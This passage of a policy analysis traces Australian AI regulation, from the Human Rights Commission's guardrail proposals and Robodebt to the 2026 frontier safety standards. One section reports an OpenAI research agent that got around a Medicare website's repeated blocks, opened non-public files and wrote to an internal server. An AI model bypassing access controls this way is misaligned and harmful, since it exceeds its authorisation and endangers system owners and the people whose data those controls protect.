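To help people challenge outcomes, guardrail seven would require organisations to provide "sufficient information" about how they use a system or what it produced. The Australian Human Rights Commission argued that this information is useless unless it is also "understandable and accessible", and asked the government to add those words.

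Dudley-Nicholson, in *An AI cop could help keep tech in check, inquiry hears*, reported union evidence that an algorithm had rated some staff at Services Australia, the agency that delivers welfare payments, as unsuitable for promotion or permanent jobs. These workers had proven records, but their applications lacked the words the algorithm was searching for. Such a worker could dispute her rating if she were told which missing words had lowered it, but a page of model settings would not help her.

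The amendment would improve the information people receive, but it would not give them a right to reasons. In 2021 the Commission proposed much stronger rules for government. Agencies would not use AI for administrative decisions if they could not generate reasons or a technical explanation. Where the law already entitled someone to reasons, they could also request a technical explanation that an expert could check. The technical explanation matters because the reasons given may not be the real ones. A language model, for example, can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how the system reached its result.

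Finlay repeated the strict rule at the same parliamentary inquiry, which was examining the use of AI in the public sector. She said that if AI cannot give reasons for a decision, the decision is "something where it shouldn't be used".

The Commission has been less consistent about companies. In the Final Report it declined to recommend a general right to reasons for private-sector decisions, citing "genuine commercial and technical obstacles". Opponents had argued that some systems are too complex to explain, that explanations would cost small firms too much, and that they could expose trade secrets or personal information. The Commission proposed a narrower rule for disputes, under which a company could not refuse a court's order for information on the grounds that its AI made compliance difficult. If the company failed to comply, the court could draw an adverse inference.

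By July 2023 the Australian Human Rights Commission wanted explanation functions built into every AI product that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. It still conceded that these functions can be technically difficult and expensive, but called this a challenge "which must be overcome". It proposed putting the obligation on the companies that design the products, which would save small businesses from having to extract explanations from software they had bought. It also suggested research and expert guidance to help smaller organisations, but did not estimate what any of its proposals would cost.

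Finlay's rule is easier to defend for government than for companies. A person cannot take her welfare claim to a competing agency, and public bodies already have to explain many of their decisions. In a 2020 poll for the Commission, 88% of 1,058 adults considered it important to receive reasons for an automated government decision about them. For companies, a ban on every system whose decisions cannot be explained could also exclude some that make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. The Commission limits the rule to decisions with significant effects, which reduces that problem but does not remove it, since medical and lending systems have such effects.

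### Robodebt

The federal government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with their tax records. The system treated a discrepancy as undeclared income and automatically sent a debt notice.

Many of the errors came from averaging. Centrelink worked out payments by the fortnight, but the tax records could show income for a whole year. A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Her tax record would show $26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits.

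In May 2020 the government announced refunds of $721 million to 373,000 people. It later agreed to pay $112 million in compensation and to stop pursuing another $398 million in wrongly raised debts, for a total of about $1.2 billion. The Commission has since cited a higher figure, a $1.8 billion settlement, to illustrate the cost of ignoring human rights early in decision-making, according to Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias*. The errors mostly affected people who were already disadvantaged. One mother told the Royal Commission into the scheme that her son took his own life hours after learning of a $2,000 debt.

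An assessment of the kind the Commission proposed in 2021 should have caught the problem in at least two ways. Consultation with welfare recipients would have revealed that many had irregular work, so a yearly average was a poor guide to their income in any one fortnight. The question about legislation would have exposed the lack of legal authority for the debts. But the Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit social security law, and officials went ahead anyway. They could have ignored an internal human rights assessment just as easily. A published one would have been harder to ignore, because welfare groups and journalists could have asked why the scheme was continuing.

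A right to reasons would have helped after the notices went out. If the letter had told the woman that Centrelink had spread her yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights, she could have seen the mistake at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, urged the department to make its letters clearer. The usual objection about cost doesn't apply here, because the calculation can be explained in a sentence. But with a clear letter, she would still have had to dispute a debt she had never owed.

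An AI Act might not have covered Robodebt, because the system only matched records and did arithmetic. The Commission treated it as a case of AI in the Final Report, and its banking tool defines AI to include "some forms of automation". The EU Act has a narrower definition that would probably exclude Robodebt. It covers only systems that can infer how to produce outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

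The 2024 submission did not propose a definition of AI. If Parliament adopted the EU's definition, an agency could repeat Robodebt without having to comply with any of the guardrails. The Commission's 2021 proposals on giving reasons for decisions avoid this gap more easily, because they would preserve a person's existing right to reasons no matter how the government made the decision.

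## One AI Act or changes to existing laws

The ten guardrails would not be binding until Parliament made them law, and the proposals paper offered three ways to do this. The options differ mainly in who would enforce the guardrails and whether the law would apply to companies that build AI as well as those that use it.

### How the three options would work

Under option one, each government agency would review the laws it administers and add any missing guardrails. Regulating a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, could mean amending the Fair Work Act and the four discrimination Acts. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources saw clear advantages in this option because businesses and regulators already know these laws, a firm that works in one sector would face less duplication, and the government could learn as it went.

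Online safety law shows that option one can work. In September 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harms, registered a mandatory code under the Online Safety Act 2021. Among other things, the code requires search engines to take steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-enabled results. The Act already allowed for enforceable codes, so the Commissioner did not need a new statute.

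Most existing laws are less suited to the guardrails. Some, such as those on medicines, already allow rules that apply before a product goes on sale, but many Australian laws deal with harm only after it has happened. Many also place their duties on the deployer. If the retailer bought its ranking tool from a software company, an amended employment law could bind the retailer but not the company that trained the model. The department also expected agencies to write the guardrails in different ways, and some regulators to delay doing so for lack of money or expertise. It thought option one might take longer than a single Act.

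Britain tried something similar when Rishi Sunak's government asked existing regulators to apply five common principles to AI. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the resulting legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It found that no body coordinated the many regulators and that developers were free to pass liability on to deployers. The department had predicted similar problems for option one. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the British regulators received principles and guidance, while option one would put legal duties into each law.

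Option two would start with a framework law that defined high-risk AI and set out the guardrails. Its provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Australia already has a law of this kind, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard monitoring and investigation powers for other Acts to adopt. Under option two, the same definition of high-risk AI would apply to a bank, a hospital and a retailer. But existing regulators would enforce the guardrails with their existing penalties, so the bank could face a larger penalty than the retailer for the same failure. The guardrails would also not cover developers who fell outside the amended laws.

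Option three is an AI Act with its own enforceable duties for developers and deployers. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would oversee it. The department considered this the most consistent option, and the only one that would also make enforcement consistent. It saw three drawbacks: the Act could duplicate other laws, regulators would have to coordinate, and setting up the regulator would take time and money.

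The department suggested exemptions to limit duplication. Where a sector's own law met or exceeded the AI Act's standard, that law would prevail. The Act could leave out medical software, for instance, because the Therapeutic Goods Administration already regulates it. The department took this approach from Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025.

### Why the Commission wanted both

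In October 2024 the Australian Human Rights Commission defended option three in one short paragraph. It wrote that every option had benefits and limitations, but that AI governance needed a consistent approach. It did not explain why the common definitions in option two would not provide enough consistency. The department's analysis gives better reasons for option three, including uniform enforcement and duties that reach developers.

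The Australian Human Rights Commission had given a fuller account in July 2023, when it described three options: a law specific to AI, reform of existing laws, or a combination. It chose the combination, in which federal, state and territory governments would urgently review their laws and an AI Act would deal with the risks those laws did not sufficiently address. The body in charge of the Act would also oversee the reviews, so that the Act did not duplicate existing rules or make them needlessly complex.

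An Act that fills gaps differs slightly from option three. Suppose nobody has reviewed how the law applies to software that screens prospective tenants. Option three would cover the software from the start if it was high-risk, and exempt it later if tenancy law proved good enough. A gap-filling Act might not cover it until a review found the gap. Option three is safer for the tenant, but it gives the landlord more overlapping rules to follow while the government works out the exemptions.

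The Commission did not expect an Act to replace other reforms. The 2024 submission calls an Act "neither a panacea nor a timely solution" to the most pressing problems.

### The AI Commissioner

The Commission wanted a regulator to give advice as well as monitor and enforce the law. In 2023 it identified three groups that needed help: businesses and agencies that were often unsure how to use AI lawfully, regulators supervising organisations whose methods were changing, and legislators who needed independent advice. A regulator that only punished breaches would do little for any of them. It might fine a retailer after a biased hiring round, but an adviser could have explained beforehand how to test the hiring tool.

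The AI Commissioner would have four functions:

- help existing regulators build technical skills;
- monitor and investigate trends in the use of AI, especially where human rights are at risk;
- give policymakers independent expertise;
- publish guidance for government and business on complying with the law.

The office would be independent of government in its structure, operations and legal mandate, although it could sit inside an existing body. The federal government would provide most or all of its funding. The office would have to consider how AI affects vulnerable and marginalised people, and would convene an advisory council with a range of expertise. The Commission also suggested that the office audit how federal agencies were using AI to make decisions. Existing regulators should get more money until the office is set up.

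The four functions do not include enforcement. Yet in 2024 the Commission described an "expansive role" for the AI Commissioner in law reform, enforcement and community engagement, while formally recommending the office "as proposed" in 2021. It is therefore unclear whether the AI Commissioner would be the regulator under the AI Act or would work beside one. A company may hesitate to ask the Commissioner for advice about a faulty system if the Commissioner can also fine it. Two separate offices would avoid that problem but cost more and divide scarce technical staff.

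### The case against an AI Act

The most prominent opponent was the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent adviser on economic policy. Its interim report of August 2025 recommended against mandatory guardrails and favoured existing, technology-neutral laws to avoid discouraging innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The Commission wanted the government to finish looking for gaps in current law first, and to make AI-specific rules only as a last resort, for harms that neither existing laws nor new technology-neutral ones could handle.

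The Age Discrimination Act already forbids a retailer to reject people for their age, whether a manager or a computer makes the decision. If the law requires testing and record-keeping only for the computer, the retailer may go back to a manager who is just as biased and much harder to audit. A law passed too early may also regulate the wrong thing, and companies will have spent money complying with it.

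The principle works less well where a ban exists but people cannot enforce it. The Commission had argued that a job applicant who knows nothing about how a tool ranked her can hardly prove discrimination. To find this gap, a review would have to check whether applicants can obtain the evidence they need, not only whether the law prohibits age discrimination.

Businesses raised more practical objections. The Australian Information Industry Association had complained that vague principles would burden low-risk uses, and a single Act would apply such principles to every sector at once. The department acknowledged that record keeping could be a major burden for small and medium-sized firms and suggested they might keep less detailed documents, as in the EU.

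Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah of the governing Labor Party, a former doctor and AI researcher, opposed a dedicated AI Act, The Guardian reported in August 2025. To reduce bias, she wanted to "free" Australian data so that developers could train models on a wider population. She also wanted content creators to be paid and sensitive data to be protected. She gave the example of AI screening for skin cancer, where tools have shown bias. Without local data, she warned, Australia would keep renting models from foreign companies with no insight into how they work.

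Finlay agreed that diverse data would help but called it "only one part of the solution". Whether more data helps depends on where the bias comes from. An interview tool that misunderstands Australian accents probably needs more recordings of Australians, but a hiring tool trained on the records of an employer that preferred young staff will not improve with more of the same records. Someone has to test and correct it, and a company would not be obliged to do that just because it had better data.

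### Does regulation build trust, and does trust increase adoption?

Finlay responded to the call for a gap analysis on 18 August 2025. She wrote that new laws should complement existing ones, but that the analysis "must not become an excuse for inaction". She called the pace of reform, particularly in privacy law, "cripplingly slow". She also argued that an AI Act would support productivity, because people and businesses will adopt AI if they trust it, and enforceable safeguards create this trust.

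The department had made the first half of this argument in the proposals paper. But the Commission's own 2023 submission contains evidence that people often use technology they distrust. The Commission described a "privacy paradox", in which people use a product despite knowing its privacy risks. In a 2020 survey by the Consumer Policy Research Centre, 76% thought it unfair for companies to use personal information to make predictions about them. The Commission nevertheless expected people to keep using chatbots such as ChatGPT regardless of the risk to their privacy.

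This weakens Finlay's argument as it applies to consumer products. The argument may be stronger for a hospital or bank, which can face lawsuits and public anger if a system fails. It is harder to say whether an AI Act would raise trust. Australia has never had one, and the EU's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare adoption before and after such a law.

Finlay's corporate examples also support her less than she suggested. Microsoft took its Tay chatbot offline within 24 hours after it produced offensive content, and Amazon abandoned its biased recruitment tool, both without an AI Act to force them. Bad publicity can be enough when a failure is public, but a tool that ranks older applicants last may go unnoticed. The better reason to regulate such a tool is that the people it harms cannot see what has happened to them, which holds even if regulation adds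 nothing to productivity.

### The National AI Plan

The government dropped its plans for a dedicated AI Act in 2025 and relied instead on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The government did not proceed with the ten guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025.

*Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists separate measures for different problems, including online safety codes, the offences for sexual deepfakes, and reviews of copyright and of AI in healthcare. The government was also considering restrictions on "nudify" apps, which generate fake naked images of people, and reforms to tackle algorithmic bias. The bias reforms, though only under consideration, came closest to the Commission's concerns. The overall approach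 resembled option one without the guardrails.

The government did create one new body, an AI Safety Institute, which it announced in November 2025. Ayres and Charlton explained in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would evaluate emerging AI capabilities and share information about risks. Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* reported that it would also work with regulators and offer guidance to the public and private sectors. These tasks make up much of the AI Commissioner's proposed job, but the institute belongs to the industry department, so it lacks the independence that the Commission wanted.

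### The July 2026 announcement

The government changed course on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in his own department to implement them. The government expected to legislate the standards in early 2027. *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Gadens, describes the announcement as a move away from sector-by-sector responses towards one national framework.

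The framework was national, but it covered very different ground from the guardrails. *AI in Australia's interests*, a media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, concentrated on large data centres. Operators would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce their power use when the grid needed it, and use as little water as possible. The ministers also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. They left consumer safety for a later announcement.

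Albanese's speech of the same day helps to explain the emphasis on data centres. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he argued that Australia "can set the terms" before AI companies build, because they need land, energy and computing power. He also wanted their investment. Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* reported him saying that it was not his goal to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia could then lose the investment altogether.

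Finlay replied the next day in the article where she welcomed the plan but found human rights missing from it. She asked who would bear the risks of AI, who would be accountable when it went wrong, and whether people could "understand and challenge decisions that affect them". Rules on electricity and water do not address these questions. She did not repeat her call for an AI Act, although the government had just promised AI legislation and the timing seemed good.

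### The Medicare website breach

The next change followed a security incident. On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's research team had an internal model look up public spending on medicines. The model was working as an agent, carrying out the task in many steps with little supervision. A statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked it. The model got around the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

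At a press conference on 24 September, Albanese (2026) said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal information, although investigations were continuing. He was also angry that OpenAI had taken until 10 September to tell the government, which it did only by email to a public mailbox.

Albanese set up a taskforce and referred the incident to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on AI. In October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

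On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose heavy penalties. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed six standards for AI companies:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models;
3. tell the government about cybersecurity incidents;
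4. allow independent assessment of their models;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to changes in standards and rules as the technology develops.

The standards would apply to all frontier AI companies (those that develop the most advanced models) that want to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026).

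Neither Finlay nor the Commission appears to have responded publicly. Her term ended eleven days after the announcement. On 21 November, Mills (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that legislation was still due in early 2027 and that the size of the penalties was unknown. The parliamentary committee then delivered a final report with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee supported training frontier models in Australia under certain conditions.

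### The standards and the eight recommendations

| No. | The Commission's recommendation | The standards announced by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A preventative approach centred on human rights | Preventative, but without any express reference to human rights |
| 2 | Principles and lists to identify high-risk uses | No test of use; the safety duties depend on the type of company |
| 3 | A category of banned uses | None |
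| 4 | Human rights in risk management | A duty to reduce "major risks", with no mention of human rights |
| 5 | Understandable information for people who challenge outcomes | Published safety frameworks, but no duty to explain a decision to the person affected |
| 6 | An AI Act across the economy | Legislation for frontier companies and large data centres, with copyright protections |
| 7 | Clear timelines | Legislation expected in early 2027 |
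| 8 | An independent AI Commissioner | A safety regulator with penalties; no announced role in public education |

The government came closest to meeting the Commission's requests on timing, and it partly met those for legislation and a new office. It went further than the 2024 proposal on incident reporting. Guardrail eight of that proposal would have required deployers to report serious failures to developers. OpenAI was both deployer and developer in June, so that duty would not have alerted the government to the breach. The Commission had not asked for a reporting duty.

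The biggest difference is in who has duties. Under the six standards, if the retailer ranks its applicants with an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have to secure the model, reduce its major risks and report cybersecurity incidents, but the retailer would have no duties unless it were a frontier company itself. Separate privacy rules that take effect on 10 December 2026 will require many organisations to describe in their privacy policies the significant decisions they automate. A 55-year-old applicant could learn from such a policy that the retailer uses software to rank people, but not why the software ranked her 900th.
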